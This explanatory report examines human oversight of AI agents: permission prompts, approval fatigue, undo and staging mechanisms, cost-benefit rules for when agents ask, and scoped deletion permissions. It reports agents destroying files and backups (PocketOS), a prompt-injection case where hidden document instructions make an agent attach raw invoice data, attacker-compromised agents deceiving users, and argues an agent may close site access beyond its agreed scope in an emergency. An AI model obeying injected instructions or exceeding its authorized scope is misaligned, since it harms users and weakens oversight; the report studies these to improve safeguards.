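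The judges limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to the facts before them, so it doesn't establish that a user's permission always overrides a website's refusal. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. The result might be different for an agent that logs in from its developer's servers instead of the user's computer. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

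Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Muse users saw a message that access by an unauthorized AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords.

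*Delegation Rights* argues that neither the website nor the user should have complete control over an agent's access. If websites can always refuse, developers have less reason to build useful agents, since a website could shut an agent out after the work is done. Other people may be harmed by leaks or overloaded systems if users can always insist. The paper proposes that websites should have to admit agents certified to meet standards for authorization, auditing and security. This proposal has been tested there only in simulations described as illustrative, but such a rule would at least let users know in advance whether a website had to accept their agent.

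Until then, an agent can do exactly what its user asked and still break the user's contract with the shop. A request to buy batteries doesn't suggest that the user wants to risk their Amazon account. A careful human assistant who knew the shop prohibited such purchases would mention it before placing the order, and an AI agent should do the same.

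## Do people still check requests when they are asked often?

Telling users about a problem before acting protects them only if they read the message. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and warns that approving so many leads to approval fatigue. But that rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because most of a coding agent's commands are probably harmless and should be approved.

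A user's acceptance rate doesn't show whether they catch wrong requests. If an agent makes 100 requests and 7 are wrong, a user who reads everything and refuses only those 7 accepts 93%, and so does a user who approves all 7 and refuses 7 sound ones. The catch rate, the share of wrong actions that a user stops, would tell them apart, but Anthropic doesn't report one for its users.

An acceptance rate can reveal little about whether people check requests. For example, when a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn about an allergy or an unsuitable dose. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) also examined whether the overrides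 were justified. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

### How many wrong actions do people stop?

To measure how often people catch wrong actions, researchers have to plant some among the requests. Yan did this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

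Some of their approvals weren't really mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would appreciate. A user who knowingly approves a call has authorized it. Without the call, the group blocked about 68%. But 12 of the 34 also approved the permanent deletion, and 12 let the agent read private messages. They may have been more careless than usual because the timesheet and messages were fictional.

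Approval fatigue can't explain much of this, since the whole session took about 11 minutes. Even people who have just started answering requests seem to approve many that they should question.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) split 80 volunteers among four request designs that showed different information. Each volunteer received 12 requests, half of them wrong. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

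| What the request showed | Wrong actions approved | Sound actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

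If people with the short description behaved the same way when only 1 request in 100 was wrong, they would accept about 91% of all requests, close to the 93% that Anthropic observes, but still miss more than half of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether Claude Code users miss that many.

Catch rates can be much lower when an agent compromised by an attacker misleads the user. In Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed the deception.

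### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

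Anthropic attributes this to experienced users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". This is plausible for edits to code, which a programmer can inspect and reverse. But the study doesn't report how many wrong actions either kind of supervision stopped, and an interruption may come too late to prevent a deletion.

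Users often interrupted for reasons other than catching a bad action. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The change with experience may also partly reflect the product's settings, because Claude Code asks for approval by default and users have to discover the alternatives.

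In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

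People relax more about some requests than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they didn't expect. Almost nobody worried about letting an agent read files, but 69.2% were less willing to let it delete them, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. If people behave as they say, they will pay more attention to an agent's request to delete something than to its request to run a test.

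They may not behave that way. The participants volunteered, and people are poor judges of their own vigilance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills review code from an agent, some of it with planted defects that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were reviewing finished code, so the catch rate may not carry over to permission requests. But Yan found a similar gap between confidence and performance. Her participants reported feeling in control under every design she tested, including the one that let the most unwanted actions through.

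### Older evidence from browsers and phones

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people responded to more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings in everyday browsing. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity, and about 70% of Chrome's. These rates were lower than many security researchers had expected, because they had assumed for years that users ignored nearly all warnings.

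People do heed warnings at least some of the time, and the design seems to matter. Google later tested six experimental certificate warnings in Chrome over 130,754 real encounters. Imitating Firefox's design closed only part of the gap between the two browsers, which suggests that their users, or the sites those users visited, also differed.

Malware warnings are easier to take seriously than an agent's requests. Most people rarely see one, and the warnings are usually right. People also lose less by heeding a warning, because they can often find what they wanted on another site.

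Android phones used to list everything an app could access just before the user installed it. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 people online and observed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Android now asks for many permissions when an app first needs them, so the user has some context for the decision. Asking about a deletion after the agent has found the files has the same advantage.

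### Why people approve the wrong thing

At least four mechanisms can produce a careless yes, and they call for different remedies.

Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has seen before. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015), people saw security warnings repeatedly while in a brain scanner. Activity in visual processing areas fell sharply the second time they saw the same warning and kept falling. A scan can't show that anyone made a worse decision, but *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence about behavior. In its three-week field experiment, people became less likely to heed permission warnings on their phones.

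Even someone who looks at every request can miss an error if errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Irreversible mistakes by agents are also rare. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions on its public API are irreversible, and presumably only a small fraction of those are wrong. Half of the requests in Hossain's study and seven of the 18 in Yan's were wrong, so people would probably catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary use than they did in either study.

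Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that alertness also fades quickly. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, and having seen an obvious failure earlier made no overall difference.

Some requests don't contain enough information for a good decision, however carefully the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user saw a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. We can't tell from these reports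 how often people approve such commands without harm, because nobody reports those cases.

The last reason people don't check is pressure to finish. One of Salerno's interviewees described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of it. Another objected that having to click every 10 seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent. These users know they aren't checking, so a clearer or more noticeable request may not change their answer. Similarly, many people accept cookie banners to get to the page.

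### Does it help to ask less often?

Akhawe and Felt recommend limiting the number of warnings, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. It seems obvious that fewer requests would get more attention, and a medical study offers some support. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, found that clinicians became less likely to accept a reminder as the number of reminders per visit rose, especially when the reminders were repeats. But the researchers only observed ordinary practice, so the patients who triggered many reminders may have differed in other ways.

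Yan's study is the best direct test for agents, and it found no benefit from asking people less often. In a second group of 44 people, an automatic reviewer handled eight of the 18 actions and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. These users still blocked only 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the group that reviewed every action themselves.

A third group of 35 people wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and got about 11 requests each. They blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, mostly because they approved two-thirds of the ones the agent asked about. Yan's design can't show why, but perhaps people who have just set up rules feel they've already taken care of safety.

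An 11-minute session is too short to show what fewer requests would do over months, when fatigue should matter most. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a longer workload of 125 agent actions. If the reviewer could handle 25 requests before tiring, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about 64% of actions let 42% through. This result depends on Turan's assumption about how quickly the reviewer would tire, so it shows that asking less could be safer but isn't evidence about how real people behave.

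### Does it help to show exactly what will happen?

This remedy has the most encouraging evidence. In Hossain's study, people who saw the exact tool, file and recipient approved fewer wrong actions than those who saw a short description, and people who also saw the user's original limits and a log approved fewer still. Approvals of sound actions fell much less, from 91.7% to 87.5%.

The median decision also took more than twice as long with the full log as with the short description, and participants rated the work as considerably more demanding. These volunteers had nothing else to do, but someone under pressure might skip the log altogether. Each design had only 20 participants, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

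The fourth design put the combined effect in one sentence. For the auditor's file, people read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it. They seemed to approve fewer wrong actions with this design than with the log, but after adjustment, the difference could have been anything from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people with either design approved 7 of 30 wrong actions.

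Naming the exact item is useful but often insufficient. The request "Send report.csv to the auditor" names the file, but it is still hard to answer without knowing what the file contains. For a deletion, knowing that the file is the only copy may matter more than knowing its name. Summaries are also risky, because a user may trust one that leaves something out. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them false confidence.

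### Typing a name, changing the design and adding a delay

Some services make users type an item's name before they can delete it. GitHub, which hosts software projects, requires this for deleting a project. Typing the name is meant to be too slow and too specific to become automatic, as clicking a button can.

The closest evidence comes from *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), in which Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeatedly showed people the same dialog box, then changed the text in one field. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after a long run of repetitions as after a short one. The share did not drop this way when the design forced people to interact with the text itself. This is some evidence that requiring such interaction helps prevent habituation.

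The experiment tested whether people noticed a change, which is easier than judging whether a deletion is a good idea. Someone can copy "client-archive" letter by letter and still believe it's a duplicate. Typing the name should help most when the user knows which item they mean and the agent has picked another one with a similar name. It would have done little for PocketOS, because the volume's name didn't show that it held a backup. For agents, typed confirmation is still mostly design advice, though it has better support than most such advice.

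Researchers have studied changes to a warning's appearance more directly. Anderson and colleagues designed a warning that looked different each time, and people's brains habituated to it more slowly. Vance and colleagues confirmed the benefit outside the laboratory, where people who saw varying warnings continued to heed them better over three weeks. But variation only addresses habituation. Users can't tell what "python3 setup.py" will do just because it has a colorful new border, and if an agent varied all its requests, the important ones would be harder to recognize.

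A delay keeps the approval button inactive for a few seconds. Delays also helped people notice the changed text in Bravo-Lillo's research, but a user in a hurry may look at another window until the button works instead of reading the request. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown after which the agent proceeds unless the user cancels. She didn't test it, and it wouldn't suit a permanent deletion, because a user who had left the room would lose the file without having answered.

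## When is asking worth its cost?

A question takes up the user's time, and the agent may have to wait for the reply, but asking may let the user stop an action they didn't want. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how likely and how serious a mistake would be, how often users catch mistakes, and how easy a mistake would be to repair.

Weighing the trouble of asking against its benefit determines only whether the agent should ask, not whether it is authorized to act. When a question isn't worth asking, the agent can proceed without it if the user's words already cover the action. If they don't, the agent should leave the action undone.

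### Building the rule

Suppose an agent is about to delete a file permanently, and there is a 3% chance that the user wants to keep it. If losing the file would cost the user $2,000, the expected loss is $60. Asking first can't prevent all of this loss, because users approve some requests they should refuse. If users catch 90% of mistaken deletions when asked, asking prevents $54 of the loss on average. If the user could recover half of the loss anyway, for instance from an old copy, asking would prevent only $27.

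Asking costs something too. If it takes the user half a minute and their time is worth $60 an hour, the question costs $0.50. The delay may add to that. Asking therefore pays when

*p × d × L × (1 − r) > c + w*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is unwanted, *d* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss if the agent takes an unwanted action, and *r* is the share of that loss the user can recover. The cost of the question is *c*, and the cost of waiting for the answer is *w*.

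The rule assumes that users never reject an action they want, which isn't quite true. People in Hossain's study refused between 8% and 14% of sound actions, depending on the design of the request. Wrongly refusing a deletion does little harm because the user can still delete the file later. If users wrongly refused a tenth of the deletions they wanted and each refusal cost them $5, the value of a question would fall by about $0.50. But if the price of a refused ticket rose by $300 before the user noticed the mistake, the same error rate would reduce the value of each question by about $29.

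### A day of 200 actions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 200 actions in a day. Of these, 190 are routine edits, each with a 1% chance of being unwanted and a $2 loss if it is. The other ten are permanent deletions like the one above. A question costs $0.50, waiting is free, and nobody can recover what is lost. If the agent never asks, the expected loss for the day is about $604, and the edits account for less than $4 of it.

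| Policy | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of asking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about each deletion | 90% | $540 | $5 | $535 |
| Show the ten deletions in one list | 70% | $420 | $2 | $418 |
| Ask about all 200 actions, users stay alert | 90% | $543 | $100 | $443 |
| Ask about all 200 actions, users tire | 20% | $121 | $100 | $21 |

Asking about an edit costs 50 cents and prevents less than 2 cents of expected loss, so those 190 questions waste about $92 even if the user stays attentive. The greater danger is that frequent requests make the user less attentive, so they stop catching bad deletions too. If the user caught less than about 17% of bad actions, asking about everything would be worse than never asking.

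The list costs $2, say $0.50 for the interruption and $1.50 for the reading. That is $3 less than ten separate questions, but the user catches fewer mistakes, which adds $120 in expected loss.

One list would become better than ten separate questions if losing a file cost less than $50, because too little would be at stake to justify ten interruptions. The same would be true if interruptions were expensive. At the same hourly rate, a programmer who needs 15 minutes to regain concentration loses $15 per interruption, which reduces the gain from ten separate questions to $390 and the gain from one list to about $404.

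Asking about everything could be worth more than asking only about deletions if the harness were bad at detecting deletions. If it misclassified two of the ten as routine edits, asking about the other eight would be worth $428, less than the $443 from asking an alert user about everything. With a tired user, the harness could miss nine of the ten, and asking only about the one it detected would still be worth more than asking about everything.

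The 90% catch rate is probably optimistic. People in Yan's study who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones. At that rate, ten separate questions would be worth about $355. The list would be worth slightly more if users caught the same share of mistakes in it, and more still if seeing the files together helped them spot the one that doesn't belong.

### What if the agent can undo the action?

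An undo function can make most of these questions unnecessary. If the user could recover 99% of the loss from a wrong deletion, a question would prevent only $0.54 of expected loss, barely more than it costs to ask. The list then becomes the better choice, because it would gain $2.20, whereas ten separate questions would gain $0.40 in total.

Even if a copy exists, *r* depends on whether the user notices the mistake and someone can restore the file before the copy disappears. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users noticed the harm only later in 10% of the reports where the timing was known. If users noticed a tenth of wrong deletions only after the copy was gone, *r* could be at most 0.9. Asking would then prevent at least $5.40 of expected loss, more than ten times its cost.

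The same study classified how hard the damage was to repair. Among cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. People are more likely to report serious damage than a file they quickly restored, so these figures probably overstate how often recovery fails.

Soft deletion means moving a file to the trash instead of erasing it. This is often the easiest protection, but it doesn't free up space until the trash is emptied. The best time to ask is just before emptying the trash, because that step is irreversible.

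Staging keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. YoloFS, built by the researchers who studied file damage, does this for a whole computer. The agent works on what looks like the normal drive and can delete or overwrite files there, but the originals stay unchanged until the user commits the changes, which the agent can't do itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed.

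In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent treated the changes as consistent with the goal, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and needed fewer interactions with the user. Users still have to review the final changes before accepting them, or they lose the protection of staging.

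A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. If the agent intends to delete a test copy and the dry run lists 48,000 files, both the agent and the user have a reason to stop. Dry runs mainly help by catching more mistakes, although the files can change before the real command runs. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI recommended dry runs before irreversible actions, along with backups and a record of how to reverse what the agent did.

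Delaying a message gives the user a short time to cancel it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that for medium-risk actions, an agent could notify the user and wait perhaps 30 seconds before making the action final. The delay helps only if the user is watching the screen and notices a mistake, such as a wrong recipient, before the message is sent.

A backup helps only if the agent can't destroy it along with the original. At PocketOS, an agent destroyed both. Software developers often rely on Git, a version control system, but Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, and the agent can delete or overwrite that folder. A backup is safer if changing or deleting it requires credentials that the agent doesn't have.

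### Why some effects can't be undone

All these methods work best on things the user controls. Once an action reaches an outside service, restoring the agent's earlier state can lead the agent to repeat the action. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the harness restores the state from before the payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns about such duplicates and recommends treating the outcome as uncertain until the service provides evidence of what happened.

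For each outside change, some systems record a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, so that the agent can reverse the change later. This works only if the compensating action exists and succeeds. *POLAR* (2026) proposes a system that works out the recovery steps so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. *Task-State Governance* proposes that the undo screen mark the effects that the software can't reverse, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

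Few published systems offer a way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with long-term memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing outside effects such as payments were rarer still. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found recovery clearly visible in only two. Products may have protections that their developers haven't described, but users can't plan around an undo function they don't know about.

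None of these methods can recall a disclosed secret. If an agent posts a password, the user can change it to prevent later misuse, but that doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. A medical diagnosis or a home address can't be changed that way. A secret has to be protected before anyone reads it, so YoloFS asks the user before letting an agent open a sensitive file, even though it lets the agent edit most files freely.

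### What if waiting does the damage?

The worked example assigns no cost to waiting, but an unanswered question can hold up a whole task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model with separate costs for notifying the user, for answering and for each period of delay. In the model, the user is available only some of the time. If they have a one in three chance of being available in any ten-minute period, the average wait is about half an hour.

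In the model, an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because it can keep working until the answer comes. For example, an agent that will need a decision about deleting files can ask while it is still sorting the rest of the folder. The best order for answering questions also depends on everything else in the queue, so an agent can't work out the full effect of its question from its own task. A question about an old folder may delay the answer to another agent whose customer is waiting. The model doesn't include the effects of fatigue, because the person in it always answers correctly.

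Sometimes waiting for an answer causes irreversible harm. Suppose an agent looking after a clinic's website finds at 2 a.m. that a wrong setting has exposed patient records, and that a stranger is downloading 1,000 of them an hour. The owner is asleep until 7. If each downloaded record costs the clinic and its patients $1, waiting for the owner to wake up costs them $5,000.

The agent could close public access to the records. There might be a 3% chance that the owner wouldn't want this, perhaps because the clinic would lose $200 in online bookings. Asking first would then prevent about $5 of expected loss but cost $5,000, so under the rule the agent should close access immediately and message the owner at the same time.

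The agent could also stop the leak by deleting the database. If there were a 20% chance that this would destroy the only copy of records worth $100,000, asking first would be worth $18,000, enough to justify even a five-hour wait. The case for asking is stronger still if the agent can close access, because waiting for the owner then does almost no further harm. The agent should therefore look for a reversible way to stop the harm before considering an irreversible one.

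The agent may still lack the authority to close access. A surgeon may go beyond a patient's consent in an emergency like this, but OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed no exceptions to the agreed scope. However, the same rules directed the assistant to minimize expected irreversible costs when the user's goals were unclear, and here doing nothing would cause most of those costs. For a step as easy to reverse as closing access, the surgical rule gives the better result. The owner could avoid the conflict by telling the agent in advance that it may take the site offline if private data is leaking.

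### When is it worth waiting to learn more?

Waiting can also be valuable in itself. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wilderness when nobody yet knew how much people would later value it. Developers who leave the land alone can still build later, but once they build, they can't restore it if they learn that it was worth preserving. Simply comparing today's expected costs and benefits ignores this difference and makes development look better than it is.

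Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares it with a similar idea in the theory of business investment, that a firm may do better to delay an investment it can't reverse if it will soon know more about the returns.

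Suppose deleting a folder of old videos would save $10 in storage fees, but there is a 3% chance that the user needs the videos for a project and would lose $200 without them. Deleting the folder now has an expected value of $4, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose the user will know in a week whether the project is going ahead, and storing the folder until then costs $1. Waiting, and then deleting the videos only if the user doesn't need them, has an expected value of $8.70, which is $4.70 more than deleting them now.

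This gain depends on the user learning something during the wait. If the user will know no more in a week than today, waiting wastes $1. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the developers decided. A user's wishes often don't become clear just because time passes. If an agent keeps a folder for a month and nobody looks at it, the agent is no better informed about what the user wants, but asking is a way to find out now.

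Soft deletion can also reveal that a file is still needed. When an agent moves a file to the trash, a user who needs it may notice that it is missing and restore it. Postponing the deletion would not reveal this, because the file would still be in its usual place. Soft deletion works this way for a spreadsheet that someone opens every week, but much less well for a tax document that the user forgot about eighteen months ago.

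### Act, ask or do nothing

The idea of calculating when software should ask is older than today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read incoming email and helped people schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to use the calendar. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high enough.

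Horvitz derived the two thresholds from the value of each possible outcome, including taking an action the user didn't want and failing to take one they did. The table applies his method to an edit and a deletion. Its percentages are the chance that the user wants the action. It assumes that a wanted action is worth $1 to the user, a question costs $0.50, and users always answer correctly.

| Action | Do nothing | Ask | Act without asking |
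|---|---|---|---|
| Edit that costs $2 if unwanted | Below 50% | 50% to 75% | Above 75% |
| Deletion that costs $2,000 if unwanted | Below 50% | 50% to 99.975% | Above 99.975% |

In the worked example, the user wanted 99% of the edits and 97% of the deletions. Although these rates are close, the agent should make the edits without asking but ask before deleting anything.

The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Failing to provide a wanted service is worse when the user is in a hurry, so the software should act at a lower probability that the user wants it. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action is more disruptive, and the probability should be higher before the software acts. Horvitz also recommends doing less when the software is unsure. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing. An agent applies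 the same principle if it moves a file to the trash instead of permanently deleting it when it's unsure whether the user wants the file deleted.

LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since an unwanted calendar window takes a second to close. For deletions, even the user's approval may not justify going ahead. In the worked example, approval reduces the chance that a deletion is unwanted from 3% to about 0.3%, which still leaves an expected loss of about $6. If deleting the file saves only $1 in storage, the agent would do better to keep it or suggest moving it to the trash. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper on agents that rely on stored information, derives the more general result that an imperfect check is worthwhile only in a middle range of stakes. Below that range, the agent would act whatever the check found, and above it, the agent would not act even if the check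 found no problem.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) extends these calculations to a robot that has failed at a task and can either attempt a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask a person. In the paper's example, if the robot diagnoses the fault correctly 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 units for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The robot should act when its accuracy is above 59%, or above 24% if asking costs twice as much. The relevant accuracy is the robot's own, so a robot that usually misdiagnoses a fault may need to ask even if an expert could identify the fault easily.

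*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks with many steps, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In the study, 48 people supervised agents and corrected their errors. They finished 13.54% faster when the agents stopped for confirmation at calculated points during the task than when they could check only at the end, and 81% preferred the stops during the task. But the calculation counts only the user's time, so it assumes that any mistake can be fixed by redoing the work. An agent has to stop before a payment or a deletion even if confirming slows the task down.

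### Should agents calculate or follow fixed rules?

The main objection to this arithmetic is that *p* and *L* are hardest to estimate where they matter most. An agent makes thousands of routine edits, so its developer can learn how often users reverse them, but disastrous deletions are rare and each one is different. *L* is especially hard to estimate early in a long task. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction, so the loss includes all the damage that follows from it.

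An agent's errors about what the user wants also tend to occur together with errors about how much harm an action would do. An agent that mistakes a client's archive for a duplicate will think that the user wants it gone and that losing it would do no harm. It will therefore see no point in asking before it deletes the archive.

People disagree about risk as well. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe, while the cautious one considered only 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less than the simulated reviewers did, but a single estimate of *L* is unlikely to suit every user.

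Some evidence supports calculating whether to ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate whether the answer to a question would improve the outcome enough to justify asking it. The tasks included guessing games, medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best alternatives, which the researchers had tuned by hand, in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers had set the stakes in advance, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. An agent clearing a drive has to judge for itself how much each file matters.

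A fixed rule, such as always asking before permanently deleting a file that has no other copy, avoids most of this estimation. In the worked example, asking about a deletion is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is higher than about 1 in 3,600. To show that its error rate was below that, an agent would need to make roughly 10,800 similar deletions without a mistake. Few agents will have such a record for any one user, so the rule would nearly always be right, even without an exact value for *p*.

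Fixed rules are also harder to manipulate. If an agent decides case by case, a claim in a web page or document that the files are already backed up could raise its estimate of *r* enough that it doesn't ask. Askell and Carlsmith, who generally prefer judgment to rules, acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify. A user can check whether an agent asked before a deletion much more easily than whether it estimated a probability sensibly.

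*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common form of such rules. The harness blocks some actions, allows others and sends the rest to a person, based on how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. If the categories are too coarse, the harness blocks harmless actions or sends them to a person. For example, a rule requiring approval for every deletion would cover temporary files that the agent created a minute earlier. If the categories are too fine, developers have to keep adjusting them.

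Developers can use calculation to set rules in advance. Horvitz notes that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, and that any threshold they choose implies some view of the benefits and drawbacks. A developer can estimate these for a whole class of actions, using data from many users, and turn the result into a rule for the harness to enforce. The agent could then use its own estimates to ask more often than the rule requires, for instance when an ordinary edit would overwrite something that looks important. It shouldn't use them to ask less often, because an agent that is wrong about a file is usually also wrong about whether it needs to ask.

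## How can one approval safely cover many actions?

An agent that asks before every permanent deletion could have to ask the user 300 times to clear the old files from one Downloads folder. A single broad approval can replace most of those questions, but its terms have to be precise enough for software to check. The harness also has to check each deletion against those terms, as an ethics committee checks each new study against the broad consent that participants gave.

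### What the permission has to state

OpenAI's suggested scope record has fields for tools, time, cost and other constraints. A permission to delete files needs a few more terms. The table shows a permission that a user might approve for the Downloads folder.

| Term | What the user permits | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Permanent deletion | The agent might also uninstall programs |
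| Targets | Installers and zip archives stored in Downloads itself that the user downloaded, last changed and last opened more than a year ago | The agent would decide what counts as old or unneeded |
| Cap | 80 files in total | A badly written rule could empty the folder |
| Recipients | None | The agent might make room by uploading files to an outside service |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | The agent could apply the rule to next year's files |
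| Exclusions | Archives that contain photos or documents | The agent could delete the only copy of something personal |

Suppose the agent proposes to delete three items. The first is a printer installer that the user downloaded three years ago and hasn't opened since. It meets every term of the approval, so the agent can delete it without asking.

The second is the forgotten tax document, a PDF saved eighteen months ago. The earlier instruction, "anything in Downloads older than a year", would have covered it, but this permission doesn't, because a PDF is neither an installer nor an archive. The harness can check the file type without having to recognize a tax document. If the user had permitted deleting everything except important documents, the result would depend on whether the agent recognized that "scan0412.pdf" was important. So when deletion is irreversible, listing what the agent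 may delete is usually safer than listing what it must keep.

The third is a two-year-old archive called "old-phone.zip". Its type and age both fit, but it contains 1,900 photos, so the exclusion applies. The harness has to look inside the archive to detect the photos. If a password prevents this, it should treat the archive as excluded. The agent can then ask about this one archive.

The cap protects the user if the rule matches more files than they expected. A user who thinks there are about 60 old installers and archives loses nothing by setting the limit at 80. If the rule matches 240 files, the agent should stop before deleting any of them and tell the user how many it matched. The harness has to count files rather than commands, since a single command can delete a folder containing thousands of files.

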